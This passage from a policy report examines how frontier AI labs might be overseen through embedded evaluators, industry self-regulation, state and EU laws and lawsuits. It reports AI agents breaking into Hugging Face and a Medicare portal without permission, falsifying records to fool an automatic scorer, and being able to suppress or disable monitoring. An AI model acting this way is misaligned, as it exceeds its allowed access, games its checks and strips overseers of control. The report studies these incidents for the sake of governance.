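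Even a fully independent evaluator would find AI harder to assess than smoke emissions. No instrument can detect whether a model is hiding its aims, and evaluators who are given access can receive more material than a small team can read. Mother Jones reports that Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, found that the AI agents doing much of the reading were often wrong or overconfident. The Frontier Model Forum, the labs' own industry body, argues that outside assessments can complement internal safety work but not replace it, since a lab's staff know its systems best. That is true, and it is why evaluators need to talk freely with those staff.

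### Secrecy and security

Labs have legitimate reasons to limit access. McCandlish defended Anthropic's cuts to METR's report by arguing that explaining what drove the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster, worsening the risk METR worries about. This justifies hiding research methods, but it is less convincing as a reason to hide how fast progress is. According to KSL, the cuts also limited how METR could communicate more detailed estimates of the acceleration.

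Labs also fear that evaluators will leak secrets to rivals or let hackers steal them. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information in either case, but its work with several leading labs makes it an obvious target.

Outside tests can also be dangerous. OpenAI has described incidents during cyber tests that two outside evaluators ran on its models. The UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately given the agents internet access, while the security company Irregular had left a connection open by mistake. Outside testers need the same monitoring and isolation as the labs, though after the summer of 2026, OpenAI is poorly placed to claim that its own testing is safer.

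Evaluators and labs have found ways to reduce the risk of leaks without letting the lab decide what the evaluators conclude. In the OpenAI pilot, the two researchers used company devices that never left the building, and staff accompanied them. At Anthropic, the embedded team works separately from the rest of METR, so even colleagues working with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's material, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

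Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret, because a lab that knows them can train its model to pass. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes systems that let an evaluator test a model without showing the lab the prompts. In one trial with confidential biosecurity questions, the secure part of the computation took just over a minute. Such systems work well for tests with fixed questions, but they wouldn't help an evaluator who needs to read thousands of internal messages to find out why staff ignored an alarm.

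Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, launched the auditing institute AVERI in January 2026 with a framework called *Frontier AI Auditing*. The framework proposes four levels of assurance, from an audit of limited length to continuous checks that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. If evaluators stated the level on each report, readers could tell a two-week test from a year-long audit inside the company, though a lab could still settle for the lowest level.

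However, a label can't replace missing evidence. thezvi wants Congress to obtain the full version of METR's study. An easier remedy would be a re-check like those in Gujarat. A second evaluator, chosen by neither Anthropic nor METR, could read the unredacted report under the same secrecy rules and publish only whether the evidence supports METR's conclusions.

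## Can the labs police themselves as an industry?

If neither Anthropic nor METR should choose the second reviewer, the labs would need a common body of their own to do it until a government does. Other dangerous industries have set up such bodies, and the results have varied widely.

### Chemicals and nuclear power

In December 1984, gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Chemical companies lost much of the public's trust and feared strict new laws. In the late 1980s, their American trade association adopted Responsible Care, a set of principles and management codes that every member had to accept. Members reported their own progress, and the association had no real penalty for members that ignored the codes.

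Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used government records of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996 for some 3,600 factories owned by about 1,500 companies. They weighted the chemicals by toxicity and compared each factory with others of similar size in the same line of business. Members did not clean up faster than non-members, and there was some evidence that they were slower.

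The comparison is less certain because companies chose whether to join. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for this in 2013 and found that members' plants polluted about 16% more than similar plants outside the programme. In a separate study, however, they found that membership cut accidents by about two thirds. A likely reason for the difference is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant, whereas pollution mostly harms the neighbours. If so, self-regulation works better for harms that members suffer themselves.

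American nuclear operators went much further. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Nobody died in the accident, but it turned much of the public against the whole industry. By the end of the year, the operators had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

INPO sends a team to each plant roughly every two years. The team, which includes engineers on loan from other operators, watches the staff work for about two weeks. INPO then grades the plant, and the chief executives hear one another's grades at a private meeting. The industry's mutual insurer requires INPO membership and considers the grades when it sets premiums. INPO also has the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can close a plant.

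The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book on INPO *Hostages of Each Other* because every operator believed that one more serious accident anywhere could ruin them all. Yet peer pressure failed at Peach Bottom, another plant in Pennsylvania, until the regulator acted. Rees describes how INPO criticised the plant's management for years without much effect. In 1987 the regulator shut the plant after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO's president then sent the company a scathing assessment, and its two top executives soon left.

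American reactors became much more reliable after 1980. The typical reactor had about seven unplanned emergency shutdowns in 1980 and about one in 1990. The regulator also tightened its rules in those years, so INPO, the industry's own safety body, deserves only part of the credit.

| Condition | Nuclear power | Chemicals | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders inspect the work | Yes, on site | No, members reported on themselves | At some labs, on terms the labs negotiated |
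| A bad result is costly | Higher premiums and embarrassment before peers | Hardly | Mainly to reputation |
| A regulator can step in | It can close a plant | Only over breaches of the law | No US agency licenses frontier models |
| One company's accident hurts all | Very much | To some extent | Little so far |
| Every company takes part | Yes | No | No |
| Members compete for customers | Little at the time | Yes | Fiercely |

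AI labs do worst on the last three conditions. Four months after the Hugging Face break-in, investors valued Anthropic at close to $2 trillion, despite the break-ins by its own models. An AI accident as frightening as Three Mile Island could change this, but only if people survived it and learned from it.

Competition also makes peer inspection difficult. In the 1980s, most American utilities sold power in separate regions, so a manager could show a visiting engineer everything without losing customers. Anthropic competes with Google, so it can't let Google's engineers read its training code. Labs therefore need inspectors who work for none of them, such as METR.

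### When slowing down together makes sense

The labs' leaders say they would slow down if their rivals did too. Game theorists call this an assurance game. In the table, two hypothetical rival labs, Larch and Alder, each choose whether to slow down or race. Larch's payoff is listed first.

| | Alder slows | Alder races |
|---|---|---|
| **Larch slows** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Larch races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

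Both labs would most like to slow down together, because they get safer AI and neither falls behind. But a lab that slows alone gets nothing. If each expects the other to race, both race and get a payoff of 2 each, when slowing together would have given them 4 each. This game gives more reason for hope than the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which a team can gain by cutting safety even when its rivals are careful.

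Let *p* be the chance, in Larch's view, that Alder will slow down. Slowing is then worth 4*p* to Larch, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so slowing is better when *p* is above two thirds. That threshold is harder to reach with more labs. If Larch has four rivals, and each independently has a 90% chance of keeping its word, the chance that all four do is only 66%.

Verification helps by limiting what an honest lab can lose. Suppose inspectors would tell Larch within weeks if Alder was racing, so Larch could speed up again and end with 1.5 instead of 0. Larch should then slow down if *p* is above one third.

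Inspectors also deter cheating. Suppose that racing while the other lab slows is worth 5 instead of 3. Larch then does better by racing, whatever Alder does, so trusting Alder to slow no longer gives Larch a reason to slow too. But if inspectors catch a cheat with probability *q*, and the other lab responds by racing too, cheating is worth 5(1 − *q*) + 2*q* on average. This is less than the 4 from an honest slowdown when *q* is above one third, so even fairly unreliable inspections could be enough to deter cheating.

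An agreement to delay big training runs is much easier to check than an agreement to stop improving training methods. A lab would struggle to hide a huge run from an inspector who works in the building, but a better method can fit into a short document.

The payoffs are invented, and nobody can be sure that real labs prefer a joint slowdown to winning. In November, OpenAI said it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). The company also said its September pause had come at a "real competitive cost". A lab that prefers a joint slowdown would say this, but so would a lab looking for an excuse to carry on. Offering reliable inspections would help to tell them apart, because only the lab looking for an excuse has a reason to refuse.

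### What the labs and their staff proposed

The proposals of 2026 leave out much of what the game requires.

| Proposal | What triggers action | Who checks | Penalty | Carried out by early December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' *Pacing the Frontier* letter, July | Nothing specific | Nobody yet | None | Amodei took up the idea in September |
| Hassabis's standards body, July | A new model is ready for testing | The body | Not settled in public | Three labs were planning it |
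| Amodei's three steps, September | No fixed point | Embedded evaluators | None without a law | Evaluators at Anthropic and, with less access, OpenAI |
| White House Accord, 29 September | A company's own controls find a problem | Company staff, a hired auditor and a board committee | None | The companies had agreed on deadlines |
| Pachocki's shared limits, 22 November | A model reaches a limit, not yet set | Nobody named | None | OpenAI published its own measurements |
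| Altman and Brockman's essay, 30 November | A model reaches one of several thresholds, not yet set | Nobody named | None | No shared threshold |

The employees' letter asked for ways to slow the whole industry, and the other proposals try to supply some.

#### A standards body

Demis Hassabis, who ran Google's AI work until August, proposed in July that the United States lead a body to test frontier models. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that he based the proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were already discussing such a body before Amodei's September essay, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards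 body*, 2026).

FINRA is a private organisation, but US law requires most stockbrokers to join it. It inspects its members and can fine them or expel them from the business. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it and approves its rules.

The labs' version lacks that support. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the labs first wanted federal oversight but then planned to go ahead by themselves. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026), they hoped to launch without government oversight by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. A lab could leave the new body if it disliked a verdict, whereas a broker who defies FINRA can lose the right to trade.

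The labs may have had little choice, since President Trump opposed guardrails. A voluntary body could still develop tests that a government later makes compulsory. In July, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argued that the success of a FINRA-style regulator would depend on its design. The most important design choice is probably what happens after a model fails. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers alone can't change companies' behaviour. She wants companies to have a duty to fix the problems testers find.

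#### Amodei's three steps

Amodei's September plan begins with embedded evaluators, whom he considers the key to verifying any promise to slow down. Next, labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

He ranks possible international agreements by difficulty, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). A ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be easiest. Common tests before release would be harder, and a speed limit on self-improving AI would be hardest. He compares the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but let each side keep its deterrent.

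Anthropic took the first step alone, and OpenAI followed with narrower terms. Amodei credits the White House with setting up a hotline to China for reporting AI incidents. This is not an actual slowdown, because the labs have not agreed on any limit to the pace of progress.

#### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promises to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor, and ask an independent board committee to make sure that problems are fixed.

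Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The Accord has no legal force. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that it sets no penalties, puts no federal agency in charge and does not specify what the auditors must test.

The companies met officials on 3 December and agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. Their board committees will also "aim" to meet by the January date, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

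The dates make the Accord more useful, because anyone can ask on 1 January whether Meta or xAI has an auditor. An auditor at either company would be a real change, since both have shown outsiders much less than Anthropic has. But each company hires its own auditor, which is the conflict of interest that corrupted pollution audits in Gujarat. There is also nothing in the Accord that would make a company slow down when its rivals do.

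#### Shared limits on ability

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, came closest to offering a real trigger. On 22 November he proposed that developers commit to common limits on their models' abilities and not cross them until researchers can monitor and understand the models better. One milestone might be a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning.

He wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it was not trained on. The model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). If *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next, its log-perplexity is the average of −ln(*p*) over the whole text, and a lower value means better predictions. For a text of two tokens with *p* values of 0.5 and 0.25, the log-perplexity is (0.69 + 1.39)/2, or 1.04.

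The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's test data and GPT-4 about 0.91, where lower is better. A model at about 0.76 began solving open mathematics problems. Pachocki expects further major abilities at 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that a model gave the right token rose only from 37% to 47% between GPT-3.5 and the model that solved open problems. Small gains in prediction can therefore accompany very large gains in ability.

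Pachocki admits several weaknesses. Labs use different test data, and letting a model reason in steps makes it more capable without lowering its perplexity, so a lab could stop at the limit and still improve its model in other ways. OpenAI's figures also come from its internal code, so outsiders can't check them. A neutral body could solve some of these problems by testing every lab's models on the same secret text and measuring perplexity per character, because labs divide text into tokens differently.

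The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* notes that Pachocki did not say what the first limit should be or when it might apply. He also did not say who would verify it, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman expanded the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, because even a perfectly aligned system could escape human control. The limits could rise as safety methods and people's abilities improve. Developers would have to show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, and the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor the models. They add that OpenAI would rather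 never build superintelligence than surrender control of the future to it.

OpenAI's proposal to limit how far AI can surpass people doesn't specify where the first limit lies, who would check it or what would happen to a lab that broke it, as Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out. Still, OpenAI gave up something by publishing its perplexity figures, because competitors can now see how far it has got. Amodei welcomed the measure as a step towards a common yardstick. If Anthropic and Google published their figures on the same test data, the labs could begin to monitor one another.

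Other declarations added little that anyone can enforce. On 9 November, seven companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral, signed a call in Paris for independent assessments and ways to interrupt models. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the French presidency announced no timetable or sanctions. On 4 December, King Charles presented the Dumfries House Principles, which say that developers should share responsibility for foreseeable harms. The principles' industry backers did not design them to shape regulation, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

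### Would a joint slowdown be legal?

American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they sell. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not need an antitrust waiver to work together on safety, and cited the airlines as a precedent (Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026)). Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult and would need government support.

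Both could be right, because safety coordination covers very different activities. Airlines share reports of near misses without agreeing to fly fewer planes. Labs can probably share warnings and test methods with little antitrust risk, but a promise to delay their next models looks much more like an agreement to restrict output.

Labs that agreed to slow down for safety reasons might still break antitrust law. An American engineers' society once banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court held that the society could not justify the ban by claiming that competition itself was dangerous. Labs defending a slowdown would be making a rather similar argument.

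Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrow exemption that would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to take their data. Claims Journal describes it as covering information sharing, so it might not protect an agreement to slow down. A lab can always slow down by itself after seeing its rivals do so, but without an agreement it has less reason to expect their slowdown to last.

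### Whom would the rules favour?

Incumbents have a history of writing safety rules that keep competitors out. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slowdown. A company that is already ahead has an interest in slowing the race.

How much the leading lab gains from a rule depends on the rule. A limit on how fast any lab can advance preserves the leader's lead. Expensive tests protect all large labs, because Anthropic could easily afford a $50 million audit that might put a start-up out of business. A fixed ceiling on ability shrinks the lead, since the leader reaches it first and has to wait while the others catch up. OpenAI's proposal of a ceiling is therefore hard to dismiss as a plan to protect whoever is ahead, though a lab that had fallen behind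 would have good reason to like it.

The choice of metric also matters, because a limit based on perplexity would restrict labs that depend on bigger or better pretraining more than labs that improve their models after pretraining. OpenAI knows better than any outsider which kind of limit would suit it. The planned standards body could reduce suspicion of self-interest by giving most of its board seats to people with no stake in a lab, and by exempting companies whose models are far from the frontier.

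### Labs that stay outside

If three labs slow down, the others can catch up. Meta and xAI signed the Accord but are not among the three labs planning the standards body. In October, Altman described three proposals for pacing to his staff, and The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted that OpenAI would soon discover how hard it is to get all frontier developers to agree.

Nuclear operators solved this problem through their insurer, which refused to cover anyone outside INPO. In AI, the companies that supply chips and computing power could put similar pressure on a lab. Nvidia, the largest chip supplier, has signed the Accord. But it would lose sales by turning a customer away, and labs that asked it to cut off a rival could face an antitrust case over the boycott.

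Chinese developers are harder to bring into an industry agreement, and several of them publish their models' weights. No industry body can recall weights once they are published, so an agreement has to include these developers before they release a dangerous model. Elon Musk has suggested that "three or four of the leading Chinese companies" join American labs in testing one another's models, Rubio-Licht reports. This is unlikely without support from both governments, because labs on both sides would have to show unreleased models to foreign competitors.

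American labs can still slow down somewhat despite Chinese competition. thezvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei believes, and particularly doubts that Chinese labs would push the frontier much further if the Americans slowed. That is a prediction, and Moonshot's near-tie with GPT-6 Astra on one index in November is a reason to be cautious about it. But a lab loses little by waiting a few weeks if its nearest foreign rival is many months behind, and the labs could agree to resume if the gap closed.

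Amodei himself doesn't think self-policing is enough. In his November essay, he argued that one company breaking the rules could endanger the public, and that compliance should be compulsory, as it is for aircraft and medicines (Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*).

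## What can law and liability make labs do?

Amodei wants compliance to be compulsory, and some already is. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws governing frontier model developers, and American courts can also apply much older laws to them. Most of the new laws require labs to publish information, and very few let an official stop a model.

### Publishing a framework and following it

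California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025). The heaviest duties fall on developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they set thresholds and protect unreleased weights. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model by the day of its release.

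New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027 and closely follow California's definitions and duties, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). New York adds a form of registration. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, large developers must file a statement naming their main owners and contacts before they build or run a frontier model in the state. They must also pay their share of the cost of the office that enforces the law.

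The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties for general-purpose AI on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Since August 2025, they have had to test and secure these models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Meta must still comply with the Act and show by other means that it does.

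| Law | In force | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Outside check | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | None required | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | None required | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
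| Illinois SB 315 | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | Yearly audit from 2028 | $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | Outside evaluators under the code, with exceptions | 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is higher |

SB 53 would make it harder to repeat Google's delay with the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Labs must now publish a report on a model as soon as outsiders can use it, unless those outsiders have access mainly to help develop or evaluate it. Google could hardly claim that exception for a model open to the public, even one it called experimental.

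The law's main weakness is that each lab still writes the framework it has to follow. A lab can also change its framework and wait up to 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. A lab that promises little can easily comply, which may be why OpenAI and Anthropic keep separate documents for their legal duties.

In February 2026, the Midas Project, the watchdog that graded the Seoul promises, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without certain safeguards. OpenAI said its ambiguously worded framework did not require them. SB 53 excuses a misleading statement that was reasonable and made in good faith, but it has no such exception for failing to follow a framework, so the case would depend on what OpenAI's wording meant. Only California's attorney general can ask a court to decide that, and no penalty is publicly known.

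### Reporting incidents

California and New York define a "critical safety incident" in the same four ways:

- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true. The laws define such a risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.
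- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

The attack on Hugging Face was the most serious known loss of control, but it might not meet the definition. Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion. OpenAI's agents did falsify some records, apparently to fool an automatic scorer, and a lawyer could argue either way about whether that counts as deceiving OpenAI. The agents' visit to Australia's Medicare portal would be even less likely to meet the definition.

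Legislators chose to leave this gap. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the final bill, late amendments limited some kinds of incident to those that actually cause harm. They also kept labs' assessments of the risks from internal use out of public view. Labs send summaries to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, and the office keeps them confidential.

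Starting in 2027, the office must publish anonymous totals of the incidents it has reviewed. The total could be zero even if the events of summer 2026 happened again. The definition of an incident should cover any case in which a model gets into someone else's computers without permission, because near misses are the least harmful way to learn about a danger, as airlines discovered.

The European code covers serious cybersecurity breaches and gives a developer five days to report them. But the AI Act mainly concerns models that a company offers in the EU, so it may not apply to the unreleased research model behind most of the July attack.

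### Protecting employees who speak up

SB 53 prohibits labs from silencing or punishing certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. They may report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a colleague with the power to act. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the lab must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway. This demanding standard makes it much riskier for the lab to dismiss someone on a pretext.

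Large labs must also let these employees report anonymously and must update them every month on the investigation. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI had no fully anonymous channel for investigators to reply, and it's hard to see how a lab could send monthly updates to anonymous reporters without one.

SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who maintains shared software and happens to find a message board for agents might not be covered. An older California law protects her if she reports a breach of the law, but many of the concerns the 2024 "right to warn" letter raised were about legal conduct. Amendments to SB 53 also removed protection for contractors, and the law does not protect anyone who goes to the press.

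### Required audits

Illinois is the first state to require audits of AI developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Starting on 1 January 2028, developers with more than $500 million in revenue must hire an independent auditor every year (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*). The auditor must not have a financial interest in the developer, and the public gets a summary and a redacted report within 30 days, according to a table by the technology supplier Carahsoft.

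The law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes a move from self-reporting to verification. The move is real but incomplete, because the auditor checks whether a lab complies with its own framework, and a clean report on a weak framework would mean very little. The lab also chooses and pays the auditor, as Gujarat's polluters did before the reform there.

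California dropped an audit requirement from an earlier version of SB 53. The requirement would have started in 2030 to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. Another California bill from 2025, AB 1405, proposed that AI auditors enrol with the state and that the public be able to report their misconduct. SB 813, also from 2025, proposed that the state license private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would have given developers a defence against some lawsuits, and so a strong reason to look for the most lenient certifier.

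### Can a fine change a lab's decision?

A fine deters a breach if its size *F*, multiplied by the chance *p* of having to pay it, exceeds the gain *G* from the breach:

*p* × *F* > *G*.

Larch, the imaginary maker of email agents, was about $8 million better off releasing its agent than spending a month repairing it. A $1 million fine wouldn't deter Larch, even if it were certain to be caught. If Larch's annual revenue is $1 billion, a fine of 3% of revenue would be $30 million, which would deter it if it thought the chance of paying was above 27%.

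The mismatch is greater for real labs. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 ran at about $68 billion a year, or $1 million in just under eight minutes. The cap was once $10 million, according to the California Legislature's analysis, but even that is less than 80 minutes of revenue.

The EU can fine an AI lab up to 3% of its revenue from the previous financial year. Anthropic's prospectus gives revenue of nearly $4.6 billion for 2025, so the most the EU could fine it in 2026 is about $138 million. A 3% fine on $68 billion would be about $2 billion, enough to worry a board. When a company grows this fast, even a cap based on a percentage of last year's revenue is well below what it could gain from a breach.

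The American caps apply to each violation, so a lab that broke the law repeatedly could owe much more. An official finding against a lab can also frighten customers and help people who are suing it. These effects probably matter more than the fine to a lab that cares about its reputation. They may not outweigh the fine for xAI, which carried on after getting an F on the AI Safety Index.

### The power to block a model

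The American state laws rely on fines, which let a lab decide whether breaking the rules is worth the price. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to take that decision away from a developer by ordering it to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model in the EU.

A US federal order nevertheless suspended a leading model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, in 2026. No state fine could have done that. But the federal government had been in dispute with Anthropic since February over how it could use the company's models. A company in such a dispute may suspect that an order is a punishment, even if the danger is real. A good law would settle in advance which dangers justify a block, who must produce the evidence, how long the block may last and which court can lift it.

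#### Amodei's two proposals

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei proposed treating frontier models like aircraft, which need a regulator's approval. Qualified outsiders would test each model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. If the risks were unacceptable, the government could block the model's release or reverse it. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he thought President Trump's executive order on AI should go further and make such tests mandatory.

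Anthropic published a legislative framework alongside Dario Amodei's essay. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the framework covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The spending test would close a loophole in the state laws, whose heaviest duties depend on revenue. A lab with billions from investors but no revenue would escape those duties, however dangerous its unreleased models were.

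Amodei's November essay goes further. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a Japanese report, sets out his five principles for legislation:

- Developers must assess the risks when they start training a new frontier model and when they start using it internally, as well as before release. They must also make serious incidents public.
- A government agency or licensed outsiders must test and audit models. If a model poses an unacceptable risk to society, the authorities can stop its release, training or internal use.
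- Labs must admit embedded evaluators.
- A much more capable model must wait about 60 to 90 days before it helps to improve its successors, and the regulator can extend the wait.
- The authorities can stop the training or use of a model that reaches a set level of ability without matching safety and security.

The important change since June is that the authorities could stop training and internal use, the stages at which the summer's break-ins happened.

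#### What a block could cost

Safety tests can pass dangerous models and fail safe ones. Suppose that 5 of every 100 new models are too dangerous to use, and that a test catches 90% of the dangerous ones but wrongly fails 10% of the safe ones. On average it will fail 4.5 dangerous models and 9.5 safe ones, so about two thirds of the blocked models would be safe. Blocking them all could still be worthwhile, because delaying a safe model for a month does far less harm than a catastrophe. But the high share of safe models is a good reason to make the first block short and follow it with a more careful test.

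#### Bills in Congress

Congress has several bills before it but has not yet passed a law on frontier models. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would make developers submit advanced models to a federal testing programme before release. A developer that refused would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The minimum fine would be small for Anthropic, which now earns about $186 million a day, but the bill would also prohibit releasing the model. Another bill from 2025, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect employees in every state.

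Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligent AI permanently. After Amodei's essay, Casar wrote that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams. Common Dreams also cites safety experts who think Amodei's plan would not stop the most dangerous advances. Their objection has some merit, because his plan depends on regulators recognising a dangerous model with tests that are still unreliable. A ban has a similar problem, since somebody would have to decide when a model was too powerful.

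Any bill that Congress does not pass by early January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress, which Democrats will control.

### Suing after harm

People harmed by AI can sue under existing law. *Be It Enacted*, an October 2025 post on the blog Hyperdimensional, argued that common law, which judges develop case by case, already applies to AI in a way it never did to most internet services. Section 230, a federal law, shields websites from liability for what their users post, but courts have not traditionally had to apply it to AI. The families suing over ChatGPT are testing how far common-law liability for AI extends.

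#### California against OpenAI

A state can use old laws to sue an AI lab, as California did with OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September 2026 and served a subpoena on 1 October, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued on 16 November, and IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) explains the two claims.

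One of California's claims against OpenAI is unfair competition, which under state law covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI misled people about how safely it developed and tested its models, and let agents enter other organisations' systems without permission.

The other claim is public nuisance, meaning something that harms a community or a considerable number of people. California argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value. This claim suits dangers that have not yet fully developed, because a court can order a company to remove a nuisance before the worst happens. Local governments in California used the same doctrine against makers of lead paint, and did not have to prove which company's paint had poisoned which child. The makers agreed in 2019 to pay $305 million.

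California is seeking an injunction, the return of money gained through unfair competition, the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The total penalty depends on what counts as a violation. The two OpenAI companies named in the suit would owe a combined $400,000 if each of the 80 losses of control counts, or about $85 million if each of the roughly 17,000 posts on the German wiki does. The injunction is probably the greater threat to OpenAI, because it could let a court supervise how the company runs its tests.

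OpenAI objects that the state has singled it out for an industry-wide problem, and points to its published investigations and stronger safeguards, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The state replies in its complaint that the problem continued, noting that in October OpenAI reported finding agents inside the company that could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

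American courts have long been wary of the defence that everyone else did the same. In 1932, a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for cargo lost in a storm because their tugs had no working radios to receive weather reports. Few tugs had them at the time, but the judge, Learned Hand, wrote that a whole industry may lag in adopting available precautions. That was a negligence case, so it doesn't decide OpenAI's. But if OpenAI could have monitored its tests by using 20% more computing power, break-ins at other labs don't show that it took reasonable care.

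No court has yet ruled on any of the allegations.

#### What liability cannot do

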